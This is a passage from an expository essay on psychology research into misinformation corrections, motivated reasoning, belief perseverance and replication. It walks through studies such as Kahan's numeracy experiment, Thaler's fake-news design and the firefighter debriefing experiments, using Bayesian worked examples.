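Nyhan has since changed his view and now calls the backfire effect "extremely rare in practice". In *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, Nyhan (2021) points out that he and Reifler had found it in only two of their five experiments, and that journalists took the finding to mean that facts do not work.

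Vaccines may be a partial exception. Guess and Coppock note that in two studies by Nyhan, Reifler and others, corrections of vaccine myths made people who were already wary of vaccines less willing to have them. This was a change in people's intentions, which can happen even when a correction succeeds in changing their beliefs. Another worry was that corrections make myths more familiar by repeating them. In *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023) retested an earlier study that had found this kind of backfire, and they did not find it again.

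Researchers still disagree about how well corrections work. A large meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) by Chan and Albarracín found that attempts to debunk false claims about science had, on average, no reliable effect. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, argue that corrections do work and that the pooling method hid this. The meta-analysis had combined results on how much a correction reduces belief in a false claim with results on how much of the claim's influence remains afterwards. In their *Reply to corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025), Chan and Albarracín defend combining them as necessary and say that they adjusted for the overlap. Neither side found that corrections generally make matters worse.

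False beliefs can last for years, even if corrections usually help. In a 2015 poll, 42% of Americans still believed that US troops had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Nyhan thinks that the effects of corrections fade while politicians keep repeating the false claims. For instance, more Americans accepted that Barack Obama was born in the United States after he released his full birth certificate in April 2011, but by 2012 the figure had fallen back to its earlier level. Corrections also rarely reach the people who need them. In the weeks before the 2016 election, only 3% of people who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check.

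### Moving in parallel

*Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2022) uses a series of randomized experiments to argue that when Republicans and Democrats receive the same information, both move towards it by roughly the same amount. They still disagree afterwards because they started in different places.

Bayes' rule shows how people can think badly of unwelcome evidence, as in biased assimilation, and still change their beliefs about as much as anyone else in response to it. Suppose Hana thinks there is a 20% chance that a higher minimum wage eliminates few jobs, and Omar thinks there is an 80% chance. They read a study whose result is four times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. Both multiply their odds by four. Hana's odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1, a 50% chance, and Omar's rise from 4:1 to 16:1, about 94%.

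Suppose that Hana finds fault with the study and gives it only half the weight, treating its result as twice as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. Her odds rise to 1 to 2, or 33%, so she still moves towards the evidence, though she rates it less highly than Omar did. To move away, she would have to treat the study as evidence against the claim it supports, which is much stranger than calling it weak. The finding that people reliably rate evidence in a biased way is therefore compatible with the experiments on persuasion, in which people rarely move away from the evidence.

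Hana's fault-finding does keep the two of them further apart. If she had given the study full weight, the gap would have fallen from 60 percentage points to 44. With half weight, it is about 61.

*Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023) is a written debate about the book among five political scientists. They largely accepted that backfire is rare. Andrew Little said that researchers should never have expected motivated reasoning to produce it, because in his models such reasoning usually weakens the effect of information without reversing it. He suggested that this weakening may be why people who receive the same information do not converge. James Druckman added that Coppock had not measured people's motives, so his results cannot show that motives play no part.

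Diana Mutz asked how the two sides could ever agree if they move in parallel and the gap between them stays the same. Little and Druckman replied that people might come to agree about facts, but that policy views also depend on values. Little added that nobody knows how to apply Bayes' rule to an attitude. We can assign a probability to "the death penalty deters murder" but not to "I favour the death penalty", so there is no agreed standard for how much a study should change that attitude.

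Some loyalties hardly respond to information. In survey and field experiments, Coppock and colleagues found that ordinary campaign messages did not change which party Americans identified with. When the researchers asked partisans to imagine extraordinary events, such as one party causing an economic collapse, 12% could imagine switching parties, compared with 5% of those who imagined that things stayed as they were. Afterward, people's party loyalties were the same as before.

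The critics mainly worried that the findings might not hold outside experiments. Eunji Kim and John Sides pointed out that most political messages show which party or group is behind them, while Coppock deliberately studied information without such cues. Sides added that experimenters make people read things they might never otherwise see. American opinion polls show both parties moving in the same direction on a few subjects, such as gay rights and legalizing marijuana, but moving apart on many others. Little saw no contradiction between these polls and the experiments, because the two parties may see different evidence in daily life.

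## Do people believe what they want to believe?

The persuasion experiments don't show why someone like Hana finds fault with an unwelcome study. She may be engaged in motivated reasoning, finding fault because she wants the study to be wrong. Or she may think it is unlikely to be right, given what else she has heard about the minimum wage.

### How a wish could shape a belief

The standard account is the psychologist Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), which distinguishes people who want the right answer, whatever it may be, from people who want a particular answer. Kunda argued that both motives work by affecting which memories, beliefs and rules people apply to a problem. People who want to be right use the ones they think most suitable, while people who want a certain conclusion use the ones most likely to lead to it.

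A student who wants to believe she will do well at university may remember more of her good marks than her bad ones, and think up reasons why her personality suits academic work. The marks are real and the reasons may be sensible, so she feels her conclusion is justified. She does not notice that she has used only part of what she knows, or that she could have argued the opposite if she had wanted to believe it.

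Kunda thought that this process has a limit. People try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and they give up the conclusion they wanted if they cannot find enough evidence for it. A student who has failed every exam will find it hard to believe that she is a gifted scholar. This fits the persuasion experiments, in which people rated unwelcome studies harshly but still moved towards their conclusions.

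Kunda had stronger evidence about people who want to be right. In the experiments she reviewed, people who expected to have to justify their judgments relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. In two of these studies, telling people they would have to justify their judgments helped only if they were told before they saw the evidence, which suggests that it changed how they took in the evidence. But wanting to be right helps only people who know a better way to make the judgment. In one experiment, people who expected to justify their predictions were more easily distracted by irrelevant facts, apparently because they were thinking harder about all the information they had.

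Kunda traced her view back to research on cognitive dissonance theory, which holds that people feel discomfort when their actions clash with their beliefs. In the theory's most popular test, known as induced compliance, people write an essay against their own opinion. Some feel free to refuse and others have little choice. The theory predicts that those who feel free to refuse will ease their discomfort by coming to agree with the essay, because they have no excuse for having written it. In 2024, a team led by the psychologist David Vaidis repeated the test with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. People who wrote against their own opinion moved towards the essay's position, compared with people who wrote about something neutral, but those with a free choice moved no further than those without one. The effect of free choice was the experiment's evidence for a motive, since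 people can be persuaded by their own arguments without feeling any discomfort. The theory might still be right, but this experiment no longer supports it.

### Wishes and expectations go together

Kunda was answering Nisbett, Ross and other critics, who had argued that every supposed case of motivated reasoning could be explained without motives. Their objection is hard to rule out in politics. A Republican who dismisses a study that supports gun control probably wants it to be wrong, but has probably also spent years hearing reasons to think so. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, point out that what people want to be true is usually also what they already believe, so both explanations predict the same behaviour. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argue that most studies of politically motivated reasoning compare members of two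 parties without measuring what they already believed, and so cannot separate the effect of party loyalty from that of prior beliefs.

People's beliefs do not always follow their party. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023), in *Reasoning about climate change*, cite a survey in which 53% of conservative Republicans said that human activity contributes to global warming at least to some degree. In their own experiments, they asked Americans to rate arguments for and against human-caused warming. Some people could take as long as they liked, while others had 28 seconds per argument and had to remember a pattern of dots as they read. If people use reasoning to defend their party, those with time to think should have judged the arguments more along party lines than those without.

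Bago and colleagues found that people with time to think judged arguments about climate change more in line with their prior beliefs. Once the researchers accounted for those beliefs, time to think did not make people's judgments more partisan. A person who carefully checks a new argument against what they know will judge it this way whether or not they want a particular answer. Bago and colleagues concede that the result does not rule out motives, since party loyalty may have shaped the prior beliefs.

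### Are better reasoners more partisan?

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues reported the most striking evidence for motives. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2013), they asked 1,111 American adults to interpret the results of an invented experiment. In one version, some patients with a rash had used a new skin cream and others had not:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
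|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

The right answer is that people who used the cream were more likely to get worse, since 75% of them got better, compared with 84% of those who did not use it. At a glance the cream seems to work, because 223 is much larger than 75 and also larger than 107.

Other participants saw the same numbers in a table about gun control. The rows were cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns and cities that had not, and the columns were cities where crime fell and cities where it rose. For some people, the researchers swapped the column headings so that the same numbers supported the opposite conclusion. Everyone also took a nine-question test of numeracy, which is the ability and inclination to reason with numbers.

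The puzzle is hard, and 59% of people got it wrong, which is worse than tossing a coin. In the skin cream version, more numerate people did much better, and three-quarters of the most numerate tenth were right. Politics made no difference to how people did in this version. In the gun ban version, people did better when the right answer suited their side, and this gap was wider among the more numerate. The researchers estimated it at 25 percentage points for people who scored three on the numeracy test and 45 points for those who scored seven.

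Kahan and colleagues explained this by proposing that people stop thinking once they reach an answer they like. If a table seems at a glance to show that the ban increased crime, a numerate Democrat dislikes the answer, so she keeps checking, works out the percentages and finds that the ban reduced crime. If the table seems at a glance to show that the ban worked, she accepts it and gets the answer wrong, just as a less numerate Democrat would. Numerate Republicans did the reverse.

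According to Kahan and colleagues, such people are behaving sensibly from their own point of view. One person's opinion on gun control does not change the law, but that person may suffer a great deal for holding an opinion that offends their friends. If this is right, teaching people to reason better will not settle political disputes about facts, and could make them worse.

This was a bold conclusion to draw from one experiment. The difference between the two gaps was 20 points, give or take 16, so the true difference could have been very small. Expectations also seemed to matter in this task. People of average politics and numeracy were about 26 points more likely to answer correctly when the table showed that the ban increased crime than when it showed the opposite. Kahan and colleagues suggested that many people on both sides expected a ban to fail.

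Most attempts to repeat the numeracy result have failed. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, count one successful replication, in Australia, six failures and three mixed results. Kahan had objected that earlier failures relied on small or unrepresentative samples, so Stagnaro and colleagues used a sample designed to represent the American population. It had 2,355 people, about twice as many as the original, and one of the original researchers agreed that it was good enough. They kept the original numbers in the table and used five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes.

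More numerate people were right more often, by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the answer suited their politics. On gun control, the original topic, politics seemed to make less difference to more numerate people. Those in the lower half for numeracy were 19 points more likely to be right when the answer suited their politics, compared with 2 points for those in the upper half, though this difference could be due to chance.

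But Stagnaro and colleagues did find that, across all topics, people were 9.3 points more likely to get the right answer when it suited their political identity. The researchers had also asked people beforehand what they thought about the topic. After accounting for these prior beliefs, they found that identity still made a difference of 8.1 points, and that agreement with a person's prior belief made a separate difference of 6 points. So the study supports the simpler claim that people read a table in their own side's favour, but not the claim that skilled reasoners are more partisan.

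Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, gave the skin cream and gun tables to 1,000 Americans. They found extra bias among numerate people when they sorted participants by prior opinion on gun control, but not when they sorted them by party and ideology. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand would expect this if skilled reasoners rely more on what they already believe. When Yu and Opfer drew the same data as shaded sections of two parallel lines, accuracy rose by 75%, whichever side the data favoured. Many of the errors were evidently due to the table being hard to read.

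In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022) showed 1,114 people similar tables about masks, vaccines and lockdowns, and found no meaningful difference between Democrats and Republicans. In *Mind over bias*, Borghi, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 504 people in Britain rate news messages. They found motivated reasoning on several topics, but it was only weakly linked to a person's tendency to reflect. On political topics, more reflective people were probably less biased.

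### Bias on the left and the right

Researchers have looked for partisan bias in many ways besides the table task. Ditto, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, pooled 51 experiments with more than 18,000 Americans. In each experiment, people judged information that was identical except for which political side it suited. Some experiments followed the death penalty study by Lord and colleagues and changed a study's results but not its methods. Others changed which party supported a policy.

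On average, people judged information more favourably when it suited their side. The correlation was 0.245, meaning that ratings of welcome and unwelcome information differed by roughly half a standard deviation. It was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives, a gap that could easily be due to chance. But when Ditto and colleagues surveyed 951 visitors to a psychology website, Democrats said that the average Republican was substantially more biased than the average Democrat, and Republicans said the opposite.

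The average correlation was 0.245, but individual experiments ranged from almost no bias to a correlation of 0.70. The nine unpublished studies averaged 0.139, compared with 0.266 for the published ones, so the true average may be lower than 0.245. However, other checks found no sign that journals had favoured large effects.

The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Jost objected that the experiments did not measure bias, because it is reasonable to judge new information by what one already believes. In *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019), Ditto and colleagues replied that Baron and Jost had confused two steps in Bayes' rule. A person's prior should certainly affect how probable they think a claim is after reading a study. But the rule does not tell them how good the study is, which enters separately through the likelihood ratio. People who judge a study's quality only by whether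 it agrees with them will never let good evidence correct a mistake. For this reason, the meta-analysis included only experiments in which people judged the information itself, and excluded those that asked only for general attitudes afterwards.

This answers an extreme version of the objection but not a moderate one. When people cannot tell how careful a researcher was, a surprising result is a reason to suspect carelessness, and Bago and colleagues point out that a perfectly unbiased reasoner would take that surprise into account. Party labels also carry information, and more than half of the 51 experiments changed only the source of the information or who or what it favoured. Someone who knows little about welfare policy may reasonably take their own party's support for a bill as a hint that they would like it. The meta-analysis therefore shows that people on both sides treat the same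 information differently, but not how much of the difference comes from what they want to believe.

Researchers can measure beliefs and wishes separately, as Celniker and Ditto did in a 2024 study that Hutmacher and colleagues describe. Participants said whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it, and then judged a study of the policy. Both answers predicted their judgments. But a person may think a policy works because they like it, or like it because they think it works, and questionnaires cannot show which. Researchers have used three other designs to try to separate beliefs from wishes from the start.

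### Wanting one winner and expecting another

The American presidential election of 2016 gave researchers an unusual chance to separate what people wanted to believe from what they already believed, because many of Donald Trump's supporters expected Hillary Clinton to win. Polls that favoured Trump were good news for these supporters but contradicted their beliefs, while polls that favoured Clinton were bad news but confirmed what they expected.

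Tappin, van der Leer and McKay (2017), in *The Heart Trumps the Head*, recruited 900 Americans before the 2016 US presidential election and analysed the answers of 811. Half of these people expected their preferred candidate to win, and half expected the other candidate to win. Each participant used a slider to show who they thought would win and how sure they were. They then read a short passage about real polls that emphasised either a Clinton or a Trump victory, and used the slider again.

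People moved further towards the polls when the polls favoured the candidate they wanted, whether or not the polls matched what they had expected. They also moved further when the polls contradicted their expectations, which is the reverse of confirmation bias, but this was mostly because people who were already nearly certain had no room to become more so. Among the 370 people who had started out less confident, the effect of expectations almost vanished, but the effect of wishes remained. The typical shift in this group was 3.1 points on the 100-point slider when the polls favoured their candidate and 0.7 points when they did not.

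People's expectations can't easily explain the result, because the researchers varied those separately. But the participants chose their own candidates, and Trump supporters may have had other reasons to react differently to a poll. For example, someone who thought pollsters were missing Trump's voters would reasonably give little weight to a Clinton lead, whichever candidate they wanted to win.

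### News that should tell you nothing

The economist Michael Thaler designed an experiment that gave people news from which a Bayesian would learn nothing. In *The Fake News Effect* (2020), he asked about 1,000 Americans factual questions with numerical answers, such as how crime had changed under President Obama. For each question, participants gave the number that they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below.

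Participants then received a message saying that the answer was above or below their number. The message came either from a source called True News, which was always right, or from one called Fake News, which was always wrong. Participants did not know which source had sent the message, and had to say how likely it was to have come from True News.

To see why the design works, suppose a person is 90% sure that the answer is above some number, and that the two sources are equally likely. She should then be 90% sure that a message saying "above" came from True News, and only 10% sure that a message saying "below" did. She should trust the message that agrees with her more, whatever she wants the answer to be. Now suppose she thinks "above" and "below" are equally likely, as everyone in the experiment had just said they did. Each message is then as likely to come from True News as from Fake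 News, so neither should change her mind about the source. If she trusts one more than the other, the reason must be something besides her stated belief.

In an experiment by Thaler, people thought a message was 9 percentage points more likely to be true when it suited their party than when it did not. The effect appeared on eight of nine political topics, including refugees, climate change and racial discrimination, and was larger among stronger partisans. People's trust in messages on neutral topics fell in between. Thaler repeated the experiment a year later with new participants and got similar results.

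Since these messages were useless, any change of mind they caused was a mistake. People still revised their estimates, and were more likely to move away from the average answer than towards it. They also trusted false messages that reinforced their errors more than true messages that would have corrected them.

The method depends on people reporting their middle estimate honestly. If Republicans gave a more moderate figure than the one they believed, they would have good reason to trust messages that favored their side. Thaler checked for such misreporting, and for misunderstandings about Fake News, and concluded that neither explained the results.

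### Team Spain and Team Greece

Democrats and Republicans still come to any experiment with different past experiences. To rule out the effect of those experiences, researchers have to assign loyalties to participants themselves. Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026) did this in *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, which reports two experiments with 1,411 American adults.

*Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* (Association for Psychological Science, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants took a sham personality test that supposedly matched them with Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. The researchers had assigned them at random. Participants then judged whether statements were true or false. Some statements flattered Spain, such as the claim that it had produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece, and others flattered Greece.

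Someone on Team Spain might accept more of the statements in favour of Spain because she knows more about Spain or because she demands less evidence before saying "true". Hubeny and colleagues used a statistical method that separates the ability to tell true statements from false ones from the willingness to accept statements in general. The teams did not differ in what they knew, as expected with random assignment, but people had a lower threshold for accepting statements that favoured their own team.

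This is the cleanest evidence that loyalty can bias judgment even when people don't differ in what they know. It is less informative about how strongly loyalty biases political judgment, because a loyalty to Spain formed a few minutes earlier is much weaker than a lifelong Democrat's loyalty to the party. Participants may also have given the answers they thought the researchers expected, which random assignment does not prevent.

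### How large is the effect?

The estimates from politics are similar in size, though they measure different things. Stagnaro and colleagues found that political identity made an average difference of about 8 points in whether people read a table correctly, after allowing for prior beliefs. Thaler found an average difference of 9 points in trust.

Thaler's figure implies that, if people's trust was evenly spread around 50%, they thought a welcome message was about 54.5% likely to be true and an unwelcome one about 45.5%. Trusting a message here means believing it, since True News was always right. Welcome news with no information in it therefore acted like evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. A single red chip from Edwards's bag has a likelihood ratio of 7/3, so on a log scale the welcome news was about a fifth as strong as one chip.

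Small pushes could still add up. Someone who gave the same extra weight to ten worthless pieces of welcome news would go from 50% to about 86%. No experiment described here tested this, and Kunda's limit suggests that the pushes would eventually stop adding up. Hutmacher and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who meet enough contrary evidence eventually feel they have to change their minds.

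Outside politics, the evidence is more mixed. Economists have often given people good or bad news, such as how well they did on a test, and checked whether people responded more to the good news. Of eight such studies that Thaler lists, three found a stronger response to good news and five did not.

*Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (Qiao, 2026) offers a possible reason for the disagreement. In the experiment, a computer secretly chose one of two carts and one of two urns, X or Y, and drew a coloured ball. The same colour could be evidence for urn X if it came from one cart and for urn Y if it came from the other. In some rounds, people earned more if the urn was X, which gave them a reason to hope for X but no information about which urn had been chosen.

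The money raised people's stated belief in X by only 1.7 points on average. More than 60% of participants took both carts into account, and the money raised their belief by about half a point. About 17% seemed to pick whichever cart best explained the ball and ignore the other, and their belief rose by 8.4 points. People who settle on a single explanation can switch to a more pleasant one when the evidence allows it, much as Kunda's student can choose which marks to remember.

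## Why do beliefs survive the loss of their evidence?

The standard of good reasoning is unusually clear in cases of belief perseverance. If a person doubled their odds on a claim because of a report and then learns that someone made the report up, they should halve those odds. It is usually harder to say how much a piece of news should change someone's belief.

### The suicide notes

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) ran two experiments for *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, one with 60 female high school students and one with 144 female undergraduates. Participants tried to tell genuine suicide notes from fake ones, a task that supposedly measured social sensitivity and empathy. The experimenters then gave them scores fixed in advance, telling some that they had picked the genuine note 24 times out of 25 and others that they had done so only 10 times.

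The experimenters then debriefed the students, revealing that they had assigned the scores at random, regardless of the students' answers. The students understood and accepted this. But those given high scores still rated their own ability higher, and expected to do better on future tasks, than those given low scores.

In the second experiment, observers watched the students receive their scores and overheard the debriefing. Their opinions of the students also continued to reflect the false scores. Wishful thinking cannot easily explain this, since an observer has little reason to want a stranger to be good at judging suicide notes. It also cannot explain why students with low scores kept thinking badly of themselves.

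Some participants received a longer "process" debriefing, which also described perseverance and how it might be affecting them. This generally eliminated the students' mistaken views of themselves.

Researchers have since found perseverance with other tasks, including tests of persuasiveness and logical reasoning. The closest thing to a direct replication is probably *The perseverance effect in the debriefing paradigm* (2007), by Cathy McFarland, Adeline Cheam and Roger Buehler. They also found that false scores kept their influence after the standard debriefing, but the influence disappeared when participants were told that the test itself was fake too. No one seems to have run a large replication of the 1975 procedure with a plan registered in advance, so the effect's existence is better established than its size.

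Perseverance also matters for research ethics, because psychologists rely on debriefing to undo any harm they cause. In a doctoral thesis, Miketta found that debriefing could fail to undo the effects of experiments that had threatened people's self-esteem.

### Why would a daring firefighter do better?

*Perseverance of Social Theories* (Anderson, Lepper and Ross, 1980) proposed that people keep a discredited belief because they have explained it to themselves. The researchers tested this with the question of whether people who like taking risks make better firefighters, on which few students had strong views.

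Each student read about one successful firefighter and one who had failed, along with their answers to a test of risk-taking. For half the students, the successful firefighter had chosen the risky options, and for the other half he had chosen the cautious ones. In the first experiment, the students then wrote an explanation of the link between risk-taking and success as a firefighter. Some who had read about a successful risk-taker wrote that a good firefighter braves danger to save people while a bad one hangs back. Those who had read the opposite cases wrote that a good firefighter weighs the risks while a bad one rushes in.

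The experimenters then told most of the students that the cases were fictitious, that other students had read cases suggesting the opposite, and that the experimenters did not know the true relationship. The students' beliefs weakened only slightly. When interviewed afterwards, they could all describe the debriefing accurately, and none said they doubted it. One student who had read about the successful risk-taker warned that the experiment would fail, because it would be "impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative."

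The second experiment, with 60 students, tested whether writing the explanation made a difference. Students estimated what percentage of good and bad firefighters' answers to five new questions would be risky. The table shows the average estimate for good firefighters minus the average for bad ones.

| | No debriefing, no explanation | Explanation, then debriefing | Debriefing, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
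| Cases in which the risk-taker succeeded | +42.1 | +37.1 | +26.1 |
| Cases in which the cautious man succeeded | −38.5 | −30.5 | −9.9 |

Without a debriefing, the two groups were about 81 points apart. After the debriefing, the gap was still 68 points (84% of the original) among students who had written an explanation and 36 points (45%) among those who had not. Writing an explanation therefore made more of the belief survive, though some of it survived without one. These percentages are rough because each cell had ten students, but the effect of explaining was statistically significant across the combined measures.

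Once people have built an explanation to fit some evidence, the explanation no longer depends on that evidence. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a scientist who works out why early humans might have lived in a certain region. If the fossils that prompted the theory turn out to be fakes, the reasons he thought of, such as good water and plentiful game, still make settlement there seem likely.

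Suppose a student starts at even odds and treats the two case histories as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, which takes her to 80%. While explaining the cases, she thinks of another reason that she feels doubles the odds, which takes her to 89%. When she learns that the cases were invented, she correctly divides her odds by four, but she is left at 67% because she keeps the reason they led her to think of.

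A feeling may also outlast the information that caused it, even without reasons to support it. In the first of four studies in Sherman and Kim's *Affective Perseverance* (2002), people were told that certain Chinese characters had pleasant or unpleasant meanings, and then learned that the meanings were wrong. They still preferred the characters whose false meanings had been pleasant. It is hard to see what reasons for this preference they could have formed in the meantime.

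### The warehouse fire

A similar problem arises when people hear a false report about an event and then a correction. The psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert studied this in 1994 by giving people a series of short messages about a warehouse fire. An early message said a closet had held cans of oil paint and gas cylinders. A later one said the closet had been empty.

Johnson and Seifert then asked questions that the messages had not answered directly, such as what might have caused the explosions. Many people mentioned the paint and gas, including people who could remember the correction when asked about it. This is called the continued influence effect. The paint and gas explained the explosions and the smoke, and the correction took away that explanation without offering another. When the messages also gave evidence of arson, people relied on the paint and gas much less.

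Some of this influence may be reasonable. A reader of a real news story might wonder why anyone mentioned paint and gas if there had been none, and might suspect a cover-up by the owner. But this does not explain why people who accept a correction still use the false detail when answering other questions.

*What happens after debriefing?* (Greenspan and Loftus, 2021) reviews evidence that corrections work better when they supply an alternative account, are repeated, and come with a warning that people may meet false information, preferably given beforehand. Greenspan and Loftus's own experiments suggest that specific corrections also work better. Participants watched a short video of a theft, and some then answered questions containing false details, such as one implying that the thief had taken a camera when he had taken a wallet. After an ordinary debriefing, some of them still gave the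 false details a week later. A second study, with 439 people, tested a fuller debriefing that explained how memory errors happen. When it named the false details, their effect disappeared.

A correction may also change a belief without removing the memory that goes with it. Greenspan and Loftus describe a study in which researchers led people to think they had taken a hot air balloon ride as children. After the debriefing, more than half of those who had formed a false memory took it back. Another 38% no longer believed the ride had happened but still had some memory of it, and only one person still both believed and remembered it.

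### Can anyone keep track of their reasons?

The philosopher Gilbert Harman questioned whether belief perseverance is irrational. In *Change in View* (1986), he contrasted two theories of how people ought to revise their beliefs. According to the foundations theory, a person should hold a belief only while they have a justification for it. According to the coherence theory, a person may keep a belief unless they have a particular reason to give it up.

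Harman argued that the foundations theory is too demanding. Most people know that Canberra is the capital of Australia but don't remember who told them. Remembering the source of every belief would fill the mind with clutter, so people generally keep the conclusion and forget how they reached it. If the foundations theory were right, they would have to give up nearly everything they know. Harman thought that participants in the debriefing experiments likewise kept their beliefs because they did not realise how much their view of themselves rested on the false scores.

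In one of his examples, Karen receives aptitude test results that show a gift for science and music but none for history or philosophy. She has done well in history and badly in music, so she concludes that the history course must have been easy and that she did not work hard enough at music. Days later she learns that the results belonged to someone else. By then her beliefs about the courses support her belief about her talents, and together these beliefs are coherent without the test.

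Harman still held that people should abandon a belief if they actively believe that their reasons for it are no good. So if Karen realises that she came to think the history course was easy only because of the test, she should give up that belief as well.

This defence works well for old beliefs but less well for the experiments. The students who read about firefighters learned within a single session that the cases were invented, so they had little time to forget where their belief came from. Anderson and colleagues themselves offer a better defence. They accept that even invented cases can make people notice a real causal mechanism or recall true evidence they had neglected, and that a lasting change of belief may then be appropriate.

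They reply that students who read opposite cases came away with opposite beliefs, which cannot both be right. Each student had looked for reasons only for the side their cases supported, like someone who draws chips from a bag but is shown only the red ones. Those reasons might all have been good, but they were a poor guide to the balance of reasons on both sides. The students could have allowed for this, because the debriefing told them that others had received the opposite cases. Anderson and colleagues suggested that a debriefing might work better if people also had to think of explanations for the opposite result.

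Perseverance is harder to criticize outside the laboratory. Someone who has believed something for 20 years has probably met other evidence for it, so learning that one early source was unreliable may be a poor reason to drop it. Anderson and colleagues also point out that a person who gave up a well-supported theory at every challenge would do worse than one who kept it.

### How psychologists respond to failed replications

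Psychologists have faced this problem in their own field. Three large projects known as Many Labs tried to repeat 51 prominent findings and succeeded with about 55% of them.

*Psychologists Substantially (but Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (McDiarmid, 2021) reports how 1,096 psychologists reacted to replication results. The psychologists first read summaries of findings that other researchers were about to retest, and estimated how large each effect was and how likely it was to be more than trivial. A year to 18 months later, they read the replication results and gave new estimates. McDiarmid used Bayes' rule to calculate how far each person's estimates should have moved, given their initial beliefs.

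The psychologists shifted their beliefs substantially in the direction of the new evidence, but less than the model required. This was true whether the replication should have raised or lowered their confidence. The pattern looks more like the conservatism that Edwards found with poker chips than like loyalty to the original findings. In the version of the study published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, McDiarmid and colleagues found no evidence that psychologists personally invested in a finding shifted their beliefs less, or that people became more critical of a replication's methods after seeing an unwelcome result.

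The shortfall is an error only if the model had the right inputs. The model took the replication results at face value, but a psychologist who thought a replication was badly done would have good reason to change their beliefs less. Some psychologists also knew of other studies of the same effect, which the model might not fully account for.

People's reactions also depend on how a failed replication reaches them. In the first of three experiments, Eriksson and Simpson (2013), in *Editorial Decisions May Perpetuate Belief in Invalid Research Findings*, asked 96 Americans to imagine that they had read about a remarkable finding in a prestigious journal and then come across a report contradicting it. They rated how likely the finding was to be valid in four situations:

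| | Original researchers say nothing | Original researchers accept that they were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory report in a low-ranked online journal | 79% | 42% |
| Contradictory report in the same prestigious journal | 50% | 16% |

Each person rated all four situations, which may have drawn attention to the differences between them. In their last experiment, Eriksson and Simpson therefore showed each person only one journal, and used a real finding about how Americans see wealth inequality. The participants were 73 people with at least a master's degree in a social science. Their confidence in the finding began at about 74%. It fell by 21 points when the failed replication appeared in the same journal and by 9 points when it appeared in a lower-ranked one. Both groups lowered their confidence by a further 11 to 14 points after reading the details of both studies.

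A journal's reputation is some evidence of a paper's quality, so it is reasonable to give it some weight. But top psychology journals often had policies against publishing replications, however good they were. A reader who did not know this would take a replication's appearance in a low-ranked journal as a sign of poor work.

### The prophecy that failed

For decades, the most popular example of belief perseverance was a small group near Chicago led by Dorothy Martin, who predicted that a great flood would come on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The psychologist Leon Festinger and his colleagues Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter had observers secretly join the group, and described what happened in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956). In their account, when no flood came, Martin announced that the group's faith had saved the world, and the believers, who had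 previously avoided publicity, began calling newspapers and seeking converts. Festinger argued that they were trying to ease the discomfort of having been wrong by persuading others, and he used the case to support his theory of cognitive dissonance.

Thomas Kelly challenged nearly all of this in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), using newly unsealed papers from Festinger's archive. According to Kelly, the group was already seeking converts well before the predicted date of the flood, and afterwards Martin recanted, the group broke up and the recruiting stopped. Kelly also concluded that the researchers interfered in the events they described. He says they fabricated psychic messages, and that Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted that he had "precipitated" the climax of the story. Kelly argues that Festinger and his colleagues knew that the book's central claims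 were false.

Martin later moved to the American West, took the name Sister Thedra, and went on reporting messages from spiritual beings for the rest of her life. So at least one believer kept much of her wider outlook after the prophecy failed, though that is a much weaker claim than the one in the book. Even if the book were accurate, it would describe a single group that included several undercover researchers, with no comparison group. The evidence for belief perseverance comes from the debriefing experiments, which do not depend on Festinger's account.

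## Which other common biases have held up when retested?

The biases described so far all help people hold on to beliefs. Psychologists have named many others, which affect how people estimate quantities, make choices, and judge themselves and each other. One popular chart, the Cognitive Bias Codex, lists 188. Many became famous through a single experiment on students. Since about 2013, researchers have been repeating the best-known experiments with much larger samples.

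### The record of the field

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of psychologists, published the results of repeating 100 studies. According to Science in the Classroom's *Good science is reproducible science*, 97% of the original studies had statistically significant results, compared with 36% of the repeats.

Many findings about judgment and decisions have held up when retested. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Klein, Ratliff and colleagues repeated 13 effects in 36 samples totaling 6,344 people. Ten effects held consistently and one held weakly. The two that failed were claims that a glimpse of an American flag makes people more conservative and that a faint picture of banknotes makes them more approving of the social system. In *Many Labs 2* (2018), 15 of 28 findings held among 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories.

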